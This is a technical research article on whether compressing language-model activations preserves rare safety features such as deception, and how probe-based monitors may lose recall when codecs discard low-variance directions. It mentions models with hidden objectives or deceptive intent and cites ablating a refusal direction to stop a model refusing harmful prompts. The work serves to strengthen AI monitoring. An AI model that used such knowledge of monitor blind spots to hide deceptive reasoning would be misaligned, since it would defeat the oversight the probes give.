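# Do rare safety-relevant features survive when neural network activations are compressed?

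## Activations, rare features and what it means to survive compression

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and researchers usually take a transformer's activations from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer takes as input and adds to.

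Activations take up a lot of storage and people can't read them directly, so researchers compress them into a few coordinates, fewer bits, a handful of active units or a paragraph of English. All these methods lose information. It is hard to tell whether they lose the properties that matter for safety, because the usual quality measures average over all the text a model processes, and a hidden objective or an intent to deceive probably occurs in a tiny share of it.

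### Features, directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the activations represent. "This text is in French" could be one, and so could "this request is harmful". Many features seem to correspond to directions: when the property is present, the activation contains a multiple of some fixed vector, and the multiple grows with the strength of the property. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write the activation h as a sum,

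h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of a feature and each f is that feature's value on the current token. There can be more features than coordinates. The directions then overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up some of the others.

Refusal is a well-known example of a safety-relevant feature. As *HARC* (2026) describes, Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing that direction from the activations made the model stop refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

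Some features are curved. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the months of the year can form a loop among the activations and calendar years a smooth curve. A curved surface of few dimensions inside the activation space is called a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break when it continues text of fixed line width. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace a twisting curve. The count alone fixes a position on the curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1, but the curve bends through about six dimensions of the activation space. A method that measures only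 straight directions would give a dimension of about six. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar gap in vision models, where the linear estimate grew steadily with depth and diverged from a nonlinear one.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Probes used as safety monitors need little extra computation beyond this weighted sum, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built several kinds of probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed monitors that Google now runs.

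Results for deception are mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes on Qwen3.5-397B with a monitor built on another language model, with both set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. The probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misbehaviour began. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on unseen strategic deception, and others whose average AUROC fell to 0.376 outside their training domain after the monitored models had gone through reinforcement learning. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

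A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many true cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the true cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. This share, the recall at a fixed false-positive rate, is the measure to use for rare events. Even a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless turns, so a monitor for something rare needs a strict threshold. At such a threshold, a little noise in the scores could greatly reduce recall.

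### Why researchers compress activations, and how

The simplest reason to compress activations is to save storage. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes about 8 kilobytes, so the activations of one layer for a billion tokens take about 8 terabytes. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, likewise say that large interpretability training runs need several terabytes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes compression as the only feasible way to store activations from dozens of layers of six models, and acknowledges that this limits what its probes can show.

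Monitoring is another reason to compress activations. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes directly on long inputs raised the cost by more than a factor of ten, because of limits on moving so much data through memory. Shorter codes might reduce that cost. Some people also compress activations to make them readable, since a human auditor can look at a few active units or a short text.

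A codec consists of an encoder, which compresses an activation into a code, and a decoder, which uses the code to rebuild an approximate activation, called the reconstruction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most and keeps only the coordinates along those directions. No other linear method reconstructs the activations with a lower squared error from the same number of coordinates. However, keeping the directions with the most variance can discard information that the model's predictions depend on. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of the 768 dimensions at one point in GPT-2, a small older model, held 90% of the variance, yet projecting onto the high-variance directions ruined the model's predictions.

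Quantization keeps every coordinate but rounds each one so that it takes fewer bits to store. A related approach learns a code made only of zeros and ones. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports, as a side result, that such a code shrank the stored activations of a small Llama model to as little as 1% of their original size with low error.

A nonlinear bottleneck autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together to compress the activation into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. Because the networks are nonlinear, they could in principle store the character count above as one number, where PCA needs six.

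The units of an autoencoder's code are called latents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has more latents than the activation has coordinates, but only a few can be active at once. The SAEs of Koriagin and colleagues have between 16,000 and 128,000 latents, of which about 32 are active on a typical token, so the code is short if one stores only the active latents and their values. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature.

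A text bottleneck compresses an activation into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one language model writes a short description of an activation and another turns the description back into an activation.

### Fraction of variance explained

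The usual score for a codec is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Its definition is

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (total variance of the activations).

A perfect codec scores 1, and one that always returns the average activation scores 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for their NLAs.

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is +3 on half the tokens and −3 on the other half, so its variance is 9. The second is +1 or −1 equally often, so its variance is 1. A codec that stores the first coordinate exactly and replaces the second with its average has a mean squared error of 1. The total variance is 10, so the codec's FVE is 0.9.

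Now let the second coordinate mark something rare, so that it is 0 on 9,999 tokens out of 10,000 and 3 on the remaining one. In general, a feature present on a share p of tokens that moves the activation by a distance a when present has variance p(1 − p)a², which here is about 0.0009. The same codec still discards the second coordinate completely, but its FVE is now 0.9999.

Real activations can be about as lopsided as this toy example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that at five consecutive layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance, compared with less than 5% in untrained copies of the model. At those layers, a codec that kept only each token's value along that direction would score above 0.9 on variance explained.

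### What "survive" can mean

In one sense, a feature survives compression if it is recoverable, meaning that some decoder, however complicated, could work out from the code whether the feature was present. A monitor that uses little compute, such as a linear probe, may still be unable to detect it. For example, suppose the code is a single number and the feature is present exactly when that number is between 4 and 5. A program that checks both ends of the interval is always right, but a linear probe has only one threshold, so it either misses some cases or also flags every number on one side of the interval.

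For monitoring, a feature survives compression if a linear probe can read it from the code or the reconstruction. The answer can depend on whether the probe is frozen or refitted. A frozen probe is trained on original activations and applied unchanged to reconstructions, while a refitted probe is trained anew on the codes or reconstructions. Deshpande (2026) proves a result in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that shows how much the two can differ. If a codec applied the same rotation to every activation, refitted probes (with a standard penalty on large weights) would make exactly the same predictions as before, but a frozen probe would read along the wrong direction. A company with probes already in service needs them to work unchanged, while someone who archives codes for later investigation can refit probes if labelled examples are available.

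An auditor who does not know what to look for has no such examples, and needs the codec to give the feature its own latent or wording. A feature can be linearly readable without having either. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie along separate coordinates. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each coordinate respond to both features, but loses no information. A probe can still read either feature as well as before, but someone inspecting the coordinates one at a time would not find them.

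Shi and colleagues' scale for grading claims about features also separates these senses, calling them representation, accessibility and identification. A feature can survive in a later sense without surviving in an earlier one. For example, an NLA's text might mention deception even though the reconstruction contains no trace of it that a probe can use. Deshpande found a similar gap in trained SAEs. An extra training term reduced the discrepancy between refitted and original probes on GPT-2 by about 11% at equal reconstruction error, but in a test on a Pythia model it did not improve probes that could use only a few latents.

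### What "rare" can mean

"Rare" usually means seldom active. A feature's prevalence, p, is the share of tokens or examples on which it is present, and it is meaningful only when the dataset is specified. For example, deception might occur in half of a benchmark's examples but in only one in a million conversations in a company's traffic.

Other features may be present on every token but shift the activation only slightly, so they too contribute little variance. A small component can still have a large effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split concept vectors into two parts: one built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive, which typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part for that of another concept brought the other concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared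 with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

A feature may also be missing from the codec's training data. Koriagin and colleagues note that a feature of prevalence p is absent from all U independent training activations with probability (1 − p)^U, and that repeating the same activations cannot add it. This might matter when following their storage advice. For their smallest SAE, 20 million stored activations, each used 64 times, gave nearly the same FVE as 1.28 billion fresh ones. A feature with a prevalence of one in ten million would almost certainly occur among the 1.28 billion, but has about a 14% chance of being missing from the 20 million. The real chance is probably higher, because neighbouring tokens resemble one another.

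A feature may also be absent simply because the codec's training text never activates it. Koriagin and colleagues train mainly on web text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train on text like that used to pretrain language models. If a model picks up a hidden objective in later training, ordinary web pages may never activate the features related to it, however many pages the codec is trained on.

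### Two expectations

The argument that rare features survive compression starts from the geometry of activations. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) proposes that a layer's activations lie on a smooth manifold, and estimates its intrinsic dimension at 1 to 3% of the vector's length in six fairly small models. If this were exactly true, a few dozen well-chosen numbers would determine the whole activation, including every feature, common or rare, that could be read from the original.

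Safety concepts also seem to correspond to high-variance directions, which a codec should tend to preserve. *From Stories to Features* (2026) finds that activations vary more from token to token along concept vectors than along random directions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that separates true from false statements accounted for between 0.5% and 29% of the variance across nine tasks, averaging 7.5%. If the variance were split evenly among thousands of directions, each would account for a few hundredths of a percent.

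The training objective gives a reason to expect the opposite. Most codecs learn by reducing average squared error, which, as Deshpande puts it, assigns capacity by squared displacement. A rare feature contributes almost nothing to that average, so when a codec must discard something, discarding the rare feature adds the least error. The geometric argument does not obviously help, because real activations lie near a manifold at best, and rare features may well lie in the small remainder off it. Any estimate of intrinsic dimension also comes from a finite sample, and a direction active on one token in a million hardly affects the estimate.

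This argument implies that a codec will give rare features little weight, but a codec with capacity to spare might still keep one by accident. Plain rounding applies the same rule to each coordinate on every token, so a feature's prevalence matters much less than it does for a codec that learns which directions to keep.

The two sides also draw on different data. The 7.5% for truth comes from datasets built to contrast true and false statements. If all of that variance came from an even split between the two, then lowering the share of false statements to one in 10,000 would cut it about 2,500-fold, to roughly 0.003%, even though the direction would be just as strong on each false statement. So a safety feature can be strong whenever it occurs and still barely affect the codec's training objective. Its survival then depends on how the codec handles a large displacement that was rare or absent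 in its training data.

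## What reconstruction error can and cannot guarantee about a probe

As section 1 showed, a codec can erase a rare feature and still have an almost perfect FVE. The FVE limits how far reconstruction can move a probe's scores, but only on average over all tokens. This section uses one worked example throughout to show how little that guarantees for a rare feature.

Suppose the activations have 4,096 coordinates and a total variance of 100. A feature, such as an intent to deceive, is present on a fraction p = 0.0001 of tokens in both the codec's training data and the monitored traffic. When present, it adds a vector of length a = 3 in the direction of a unit vector u. Nothing else in the model adds to the activations along u, so the coordinate along u is 3 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on all others.

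This feature is easy to detect on the tokens where it occurs. If all 4,096 coordinates had the same variance, each would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so 3 is a very large value. A probe that flags every token whose coordinate along u is above 1.5 makes no mistakes on the original activations.

### Erasing the feature costs almost nothing

By the formula in section 1, the feature's variance is about 0.0009. That is also the mean squared error of a codec that copies everything else exactly and replaces the coordinate along u with its average. The codec's FVE is

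1 − 0.0009/100 = 0.999991.

The probe now catches none of the true cases, because every reconstruction has the same value along u.

A codec with an FVE below 0.999991 could therefore have erased the feature completely. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, with FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8, would leave an error of 20 to 40 in this example, more than 20,000 times the error that erasing the feature would add. Even a codec with an FVE of 0.999 could erase a hundred such features, each with its own direction, and stay within its total error of 0.1.

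Compression can also discard information that the model uses all the time. In the GPT-2 experiment from *Variance Is Not Importance*, even keeping 256 of the 768 directions, with about 99.9% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 145. The paper proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it, but PCA selects directions by variance alone. A probe for a rare feature is an extreme case because it depends entirely on a direction with almost no variance.

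### A limit on every token's error protects every case

Write the probe's score as w·h + b, where h is the activation, w holds the probe's weights and b sets the threshold. The probe flags a token when the score is positive. If the codec turns h into h + e, the score changes by w·e, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|w·e| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖e‖,

where the double bars denote a vector's length. Call the distance between a token's score and zero its margin. If the margin is larger than ‖w‖ ‖e‖, the probe's decision can't change.

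In the example, w = u and b = −1.5, so the weights have length 1 and every token has a margin of 1.5. If a codec's error is shorter than 1.5 on every token, the codec preserves all of the probe's decisions, however rare the feature is.

Rounding can provide such a limit. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes a uniform quantizer, which rounds each coordinate to a grid with step Δ and so makes an error of at most Δ/2 in each. Over 4,096 coordinates, the length of the error is at most √4096 × Δ/2 = 32Δ, and a step of 0.046 keeps this below 1.5. With six bits per coordinate, a grid with that step runs from about −1.45 to 1.45, or more than nine standard deviations each way if all coordinates have the same variance. The quantizer clips values outside that range to the nearest end of the grid, and the limit no longer holds.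 This can happen in practice because a few coordinates of real activations can be far larger than the rest.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the whole error points along w. Rounding errors in thousands of coordinates usually mostly cancel when the probe adds them up. But the bound covers every probe with the same length and margin, including probes nobody has trained yet.

### A limit on the average error does not

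Most learned codecs come with no limit on each token's error. Their developers instead report the mean squared error D, which is the average of ‖e‖² over all tokens. By Markov's inequality, at most a share D/m² of tokens can have a squared error of m² or more, because a larger share would push the average above D. A probe with weights of length 1 can change its decision on a token with margin m only if the squared error there is at least m². Therefore, at most a share D/m² of all tokens can have margin m and have the probe's decision changed by compression.

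Nothing in this argument controls where the changed decisions fall, and they could all fall on the true cases. Since true cases make up only a share p of tokens, the share of them that the probe now misses can be as high as

(D/m²) / p = D/(p m²).

With m = 1.5 and p = 0.0001, a guarantee of missing fewer than 10% of true cases requires

D < 0.1 × 0.0001 × 2.25 = 0.0000225,

which corresponds to an FVE above 0.999999775. This is 40 times stricter than the 0.0009 that complete erasure costs. A factor of 10 comes from asking about a tenth of the true cases and a factor of 4 from the fact that moving a score by 1.5 costs a quarter as much squared error as moving it by 3.

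The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. A codec that moves a tenth of the true cases by 1.5 towards the threshold and changes nothing else has an error of exactly 0.0000225.

The guarantee is much stronger for common cases. An error of D = 0.0225, or an FVE of 0.999775, guarantees that at most 1% of all tokens change sides. For the true cases, the same formula gives an upper limit of 10,000%, which guarantees nothing. Even the 1% limit is of little use for monitoring rare events, because the changes could all be false alarms, about a hundred for each true case.

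The average error bounds the worst case, and a real codec may do far better. Measuring the error only on tokens where the feature is present gives a bound that doesn't depend on prevalence. If D₊ is the mean squared error on those tokens, the probe misses at most D₊/m² of them. In the example, D₊ below 0.225 would be enough for the 10% guarantee. Measuring the average of (w·e)² on those tokens would be better still, because errors at right angles to w don't affect the probe. Either measurement needs labelled examples, which can come from a benchmark where the feature is common, as long as the codec was not trained on it.

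These bounds apply to a frozen probe. With enough labelled data, a refitted probe can do at least as well, because the frozen probe is one possible result of refitting.

### A probe can survive a bad reconstruction

A low FVE does not show that a probe will fail. In the example, a codec that stores only the coordinate along u has an FVE of 0.000009, and the probe still makes no mistakes.

A change of scale, like the rotation in section 1, can damage a frozen probe without affecting a refitted one. If the decoder halved every activation's deviation from the average, the FVE would be 0.75, and the feature would read about 1.5, right at the frozen probe's threshold.

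Quantizers that use randomness provide more realistic cases. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no training data and aims to preserve inner products, which are what a linear probe computes. At one bit per coordinate, it multiplies the activation by a random matrix and stores only the signs of the results, along with the activation's length. The paper proves that, for any single activation h and any weights w, the estimate of w·h is right on average and has an expected squared error of about 1.57 ‖w‖² ‖h‖²/d, where d is the number of coordinates.

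In the example, ‖h‖² averages 100 after subtracting the mean activation, so the expected squared error in the probe's score is about 0.04 and a typical error is about 0.2. Changing the probe's decision would take an error of at least 1.5, more than seven times that. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, puts the chance of a changed decision below 2% for each token, however rare.

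The reconstruction, however, is worse than returning the average every time. The squared errors along 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to about 1.57 times the squared length of the activation, so the FVE is about −0.57. Zandieh and colleagues also describe a version tuned for squared error, which at one bit would reach an FVE of 0.64. But they point out that this version shrinks inner products. At one bit it shrinks them to about 64% of their original size on average, so the feature in the example would read 1.9 instead of 3. Tuning for FVE therefore brings the reconstructions much closer to the originals but makes the feature harder to detect with a frozen probe.

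Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found a similar mismatch in images. They projected small photographs from Tiny ImageNet onto part of the pixel space and trained classifiers on the result. A classifier trained on the highest-variance directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on the lowest-variance directions, which held only 20%, reached 55%. The mismatch mostly disappeared on images without backgrounds, probably because much of the variance then comes from the object being classified.

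They also trained pairs of autoencoders on a ten-class set of photographs. One autoencoder in each pair had an added training term that rewarded correct classification from the code. At a given reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Each class made up roughly a tenth of the data. If reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a code preserves properties this common, there is no reason to expect it to be a better guide for rare ones.

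### Codecs with a limited number of dimensions

How a codec treats the example's feature depends a great deal on what the codec must limit. PCA limits the number of dimensions, and it keeps u only after every direction with a variance above 0.0009. Halving the feature's prevalence halves its variance, so PCA ranks it lower.

In the example, the feature has a direction of its own. In a real model, u would overlap with directions that vary for other reasons, so PCA would keep part of the feature. If the kept directions contain a share c of u's squared length, the feature's displacement along u shrinks from 3 to 3c. If we ignore changes in the background, the frozen probe fails once c drops below one half. A refitted probe could use the part of u that remains, along which the displacement is 3√c. For a random direction, c would be about the share of dimensions kept. Section 1 mentioned evidence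 that concept directions have more variance than random ones, which suggests that c is larger for them.

One could change what PCA optimises. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) studied data with two groups, such as photographs of men and women. PCA reconstructed the women's faces less accurately even when the sample contained equal numbers of men and women, so unequal prevalence is not the only reason PCA can favour one group. Their alternative measures how much more reconstruction error each group has, on average, under the shared projection than under the best projection for that group alone. It then minimises the larger of these two differences.

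In the example, the groups would be tokens with the feature and tokens without it. Each average is taken within a group, so the feature's prevalence no longer matters. Losing u adds about 9 per token to the first group's error, far more than losing most other directions would. Samadi and colleagues prove that one extra dimension is enough for an efficient algorithm to match the best possible fair result for two groups, and that k groups need at most k − 1 extra dimensions. That is a small increase, but someone has to label each token by group before the compression starts.

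A random projection treats all directions alike and needs no labels. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of k rows of independent random numbers, each with variance 1/k. If one applies the same matrix to the probe's weights, the inner product of the two short vectors is right on average, and for normally distributed entries its variance is

(‖w‖² ‖h‖² + (w·h)²) / k.

With k = 1,000, about a quarter of the original length, the typical error on a harmless token in the example is 0.32. A false alarm requires an error almost five times that size, which should happen on only a few tokens per million. With k = 400, the typical error is 0.5, and a false alarm requires an error only three times that size. If the errors are roughly normal, the probe still catches more than 99% of the 100 true cases in a million tokens, but it also raises about 1,350 false alarms.

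The random projection therefore preserves the rare feature about as well as a common one of the same strength. Rarity instead changes how much noise the monitor can tolerate. Measured by FVE, the random projection is a poor codec, because projecting onto 1,000 random directions out of 4,096 keeps only about 24% of the variance on average. PCA with the same number of directions would keep at least that much and usually far more.

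### Codecs with a limited number of bits

A codec that has to economise on bits can give different coordinates different precision. The classical rule for this is reverse water-filling. With b bits, a good quantizer can bring the error in a normally distributed coordinate of variance σ² down to about σ² × 2^(−2b). Each further bit helps less than the one before, so the best allocation keeps spending on whichever coordinate currently has the largest error. This ends with every coordinate that received bits at the same error θ, called the water level:

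b = ½ log₂(σ²/θ) if σ² > θ, and b = 0 otherwise.

Coordinates whose variance is below the water level get zero bits, and the decoder replaces each one with its average. Laus and colleagues note that one can also view methods that drop dimensions as giving zero bits to some components.

Working codecs discard some low-variance directions entirely. Much of the evidence concerns the KV cache, the store of keys and values that a transformer keeps for earlier tokens. The codec in *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) gives zero bits to a substantial number of low-variance components. In *SpecZip*, Kim, Kil and colleagues (2026) applied reverse water-filling to stored activations from five layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. At 16-fold compression, 58% of the directions received no bits, and together these accounted for only about 0.3% of the activations' squared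 length.

The example's feature, whose variance is 0.0009, could start to receive bits at a lower FVE than the calculation for complete erasure suggests. When the water level is 0.0009, each of the 4,096 coordinates contributes at most 0.0009 of error, for a total of at most 3.7. The FVE at which u starts to receive bits could therefore be as low as 0.963. Dividing the rounding error in Kim and colleagues' experiments by the number of directions that received bits gives a rough estimate of the water level. Scaled to a total variance of 100, this is about 0.0003 at 16-fold compression and 0.006 at 64-fold, so a feature like the one in the example would receive bits at 16-fold compression but not at 64-fold.

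Allocating a bit or two to u may not be enough to preserve the feature. The standard deviation along u is √0.0009 = 0.03, so the feature's value of 3 is about 100 standard deviations from the mean. A two-bit quantizer with a range suited to a normal distribution with that standard deviation has its highest level near 0.05, so it would store the 3 as about 0.05, far below the probe's threshold of 1.5. Setting the range from the largest value in a calibration sample would avoid this if the feature occurs in the sample, but a sample of 10,000 independent tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it.

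Kim and colleagues also show why the total error is a poor guide to how a codec treats weak directions. They split it into the variance along directions that received no bits and the rounding error along the others. They trained drafters, small models that guess a larger model's next few tokens, on compressed activations and then ran them on exact ones. At a fixed 765 bytes per token, coding 4,500 directions coarsely gave a relative error of 0.099, and coding 2,000 more precisely gave 0.057. The drafter trained on the version with the larger error did better, keeping 98.8% of its normal performance, compared with 96.1% for the other.

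A drafter can't learn anything about a direction that never varies in its training data. When that direction varies in use, the untrained weights turn the variation into noise. A probe trained on an archive of compressed activations and then run on live ones could have the same problem. Starting the probe's weights at zero, with the usual penalty on large weights, would avoid the noise, but the probe still couldn't detect anything along those directions.

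### Reporting a rare event takes very few bits

Reverse water-filling treats each coordinate as normally distributed, but the coordinate along u is almost always 0 and occasionally 3. An ideal code could exploit this by omitting the coordinate and separately listing the tokens on which the feature occurs.

The cost of such a list, in bits per token, is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

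For p = 0.0001, the terms are about 0.00133 and 0.00014, which add up to about 0.0015 bits per token. For a billion tokens, the list would take up about 184 kilobytes, compared with 8 terabytes for the uncompressed activations.

To decide whether the list is worth its bits, one has to compare it with what the same bits would achieve elsewhere. Under reverse water-filling, the error of a coded coordinate falls at a rate of 2 ln 2 × θ, or about 1.386θ, per additional bit. *SPECTRA* (2026), which uses the rule to compress KV caches, derives the same relation between the water level and the price of a bit. The list saves 0.0009 of error for 0.00147 bits, or 0.611 per bit. It pays when

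0.611 > 1.386θ, that is, when θ < 0.44.

(A code that reported only some of the occurrences could pay at slightly higher water levels, so 0.44 is the break-even point for reporting all of them.)

For small p, the break-even level is approximately a²/(2(1 + ln(1/p))). It depends on prevalence only through its logarithm, because recording a rarer feature removes less error but also takes a shorter list. By contrast, the variance that PCA uses falls in proportion to p.

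| Prevalence p | Variance, by which PCA ranks the feature | Bits per token to report every occurrence | Reporting pays when the water level is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 | 0.44 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.000021 | 0.30 |

Suppose that nearly all of the variance comes from 100 directions with a variance of 1 each. At a water level of 0.44, each of these directions has an error of 0.44, so the FVE is only 0.56. An ideal code would already encode the rare feature at that FVE, while PCA would add u only as its 101st direction, after reaching an FVE of 0.99999.

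The most important assumption behind this result is that the encoder can tell when the feature is present. If unrelated activity along u had a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1.5 would flag about 7% of ordinary tokens, or about 670 false reports for each real one. The calculation also assumes that the feature occurs independently of the rest of the activation. If the decoder could partly predict the feature from the rest of the code, the list would take even fewer bits, but it would also reduce the error by less, because the decoder could use its prediction without the list.

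The feature's strength may vary, though. Chang (2009), in *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, analysed signals that are usually zero and otherwise normally distributed. A simple code lists the positions of the nonzero values and then describes each value. Chang proved that no code can do much better when nonzero values are rare and the permitted error is small. In the example, using five bits to describe the strength of each occurrence would add 0.0005 bits per token.

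The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that the code can be longer on some tokens than on others, or can cover many tokens jointly. Otherwise, the feature can't be encoded in 0.0015 bits per token. Kim and colleagues' codec gives every token a code of the same length. If each token had to carry its own yes-or-no bit for the feature, the bit would be worth including only at water levels below 0.00065, a threshold almost 700 times lower than with the list. Variable-length coding doesn't help if the codec applies it after discarding the low-variance components, because the information about the feature is already gone.

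### What a nonlinear bottleneck could do

A nonlinear encoder could keep the feature without using an extra dimension. Suppose one number in its code normally lies between 0 and 1. The encoder could add 10 to that number whenever the feature is present. When the decoder receives a value above 10, it could subtract 10 and add 3u to the reconstruction. This would preserve both the original number and the feature exactly, or with slightly less precision if the codec also limits bits.

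Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension. One could, for example, push a number up and the other push it down, so that a decoder reads positive values as one feature and negative values as the other. As the features become rarer, they occur together less often and such a decoder becomes almost perfect, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show that this kind of sharing can work on a larger scale.

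The number of dimensions needed for many features at once depends on how many are active together. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that works for every combination needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while methods that search for a sparse explanation need a number proportional to it, up to a logarithmic factor. With 50 active features, and ignoring constants, that is roughly 2,500 dimensions compared with a few hundred. How often any particular feature occurs doesn't directly affect these requirements. But the sparse methods only work if the feature directions are known, and the guarantees weaken when much of the activation isn't sparse.

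However, ordinary training hardly rewards an autoencoder for finding such a solution. If a codec in the example has an FVE of 0.9, its error is 10, and learning to keep the feature would lower that by 0.0009, or 0.009%. Training rewards an equally small improvement on common tokens just as much. With 4,096 tokens in each training step, about two steps in three would contain no instance of the feature. Balestriero and LeCun found that their autoencoders learned high-variance directions first and low-variance ones much later, so training might end before the autoencoder learns to keep the feature.

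Training can miss sparse structure even when all of the data has it. Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, studied autoencoders that compress each input to a list of signs and reconstruct it with a linear decoder. In their data, each coordinate had a normally distributed value on a fixed share of examples and was zero on the rest. They proved that gradient descent reaches the same error as on data with no zeros. Adding a nonlinear function after the decoder lowered the error, and a multi-layer decoder modeled on a known recovery algorithm lowered it further. A generic deep decoder did no better than the simpler nonlinear one, which they attribute to the difficulty of training it.

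In that setting every coordinate is equally sparse, so the theorem doesn't cover one rare feature among common ones, and the experiments used values of p far higher than 0.0001. The theorem does show that training an autoencoder may fail to find a better code even when one exists, and that the form of the decoder matters.

### Features that someone has named in advance

If a probe already exists, one can avoid these difficulties by computing its score on the original activation and storing that score with the code. At two bytes per token, the score adds 0.02% to the size of an uncompressed activation of 4,096 numbers, or 0.4% to a code 16 times smaller. Scores for a hundred probes would take 200 bytes per token.

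The stored score can also correct the reconstruction. If s is the original value of w·h and ĥ is the reconstruction, replace ĥ with

ĥ + (s − w·ĥ) w/‖w‖².

The frozen probe now gives exactly its original score. The squared error doesn't increase, because the correction only removes the part of the error along w, which contributes (w·e)²/‖w‖² to the squared error. With several probes, the correction can remove the error along all of their directions together.

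The same goes for the other remedies in this section. Fair PCA needs to know which tokens have the feature, and Balestriero and LeCun's additional training term needs class labels. They found that training an autoencoder to restore masked image patches could improve classification without labels, but the best patch size varied between datasets and is hard to choose without knowing the eventual task. They also proved that, in the linear case, adding normally distributed noise has no such benefit.

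The hard case is a feature that nobody has named when the activations are compressed. An investigator might learn of a new kind of deceptive behaviour next year and want to search last year's stored activations for it. No one will have stored a score for it, and a score from an existing deception probe may not help if the new behaviour lies along another direction. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish probes, which test for a property chosen in advance, from sparse autoencoders and related methods, which look for directions in unlabelled data.

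Codecs that ignore the data, such as plain rounding, random projection and the method of Zandieh and colleagues, give rare features some protection because their guarantees apply to any direction, regardless of what was common in a training set. But they can reduce ordinary performance more than codecs that allocate bits by variance. In Kim and colleagues' comparison at 16-fold compression, drafters trained on activations compressed with TurboQuant, which ignores the data, kept 80.6% of their normal performance, while drafters trained with the variance-based codecs kept more than 99%. An engineer who judges codecs by performance on ordinary text will therefore tend to choose one that gives weak and rare directions the fewest bits.

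## Synthetic data in which the rare features are known

With synthetic data, researchers can count how many features a codec has lost. They can't do this with a real language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. They choose the feature directions, how often each feature occurs and how strong it is, add up the active features to make artificial activations, and train a codec on the result. They then compare what the codec learned with the features they chose, including the rare ones.

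Nearly all of these experiments use SAEs and test whether each feature gets its own latent, which an auditor without labelled examples would need.

### Common features get latents first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. Feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of tokens, and the SAE gives it nᵢ of its N latents. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the resulting loss when the feature occurs, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty for active latents. If each latent serves only one feature, and different features lie at right angles to each other, the losses add up:

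total loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N.

In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present at strength 1. If a feature has no latent, the loss is 1 each time it occurs. Giving it a latent makes the reconstruction perfect and leaves only the sparsity penalty λ. A latent for feature i, which occurs with probability pᵢ, therefore reduces the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the loss is lowest when N latents represent the N most common features. A larger SAE finds the same features plus some rarer ones.

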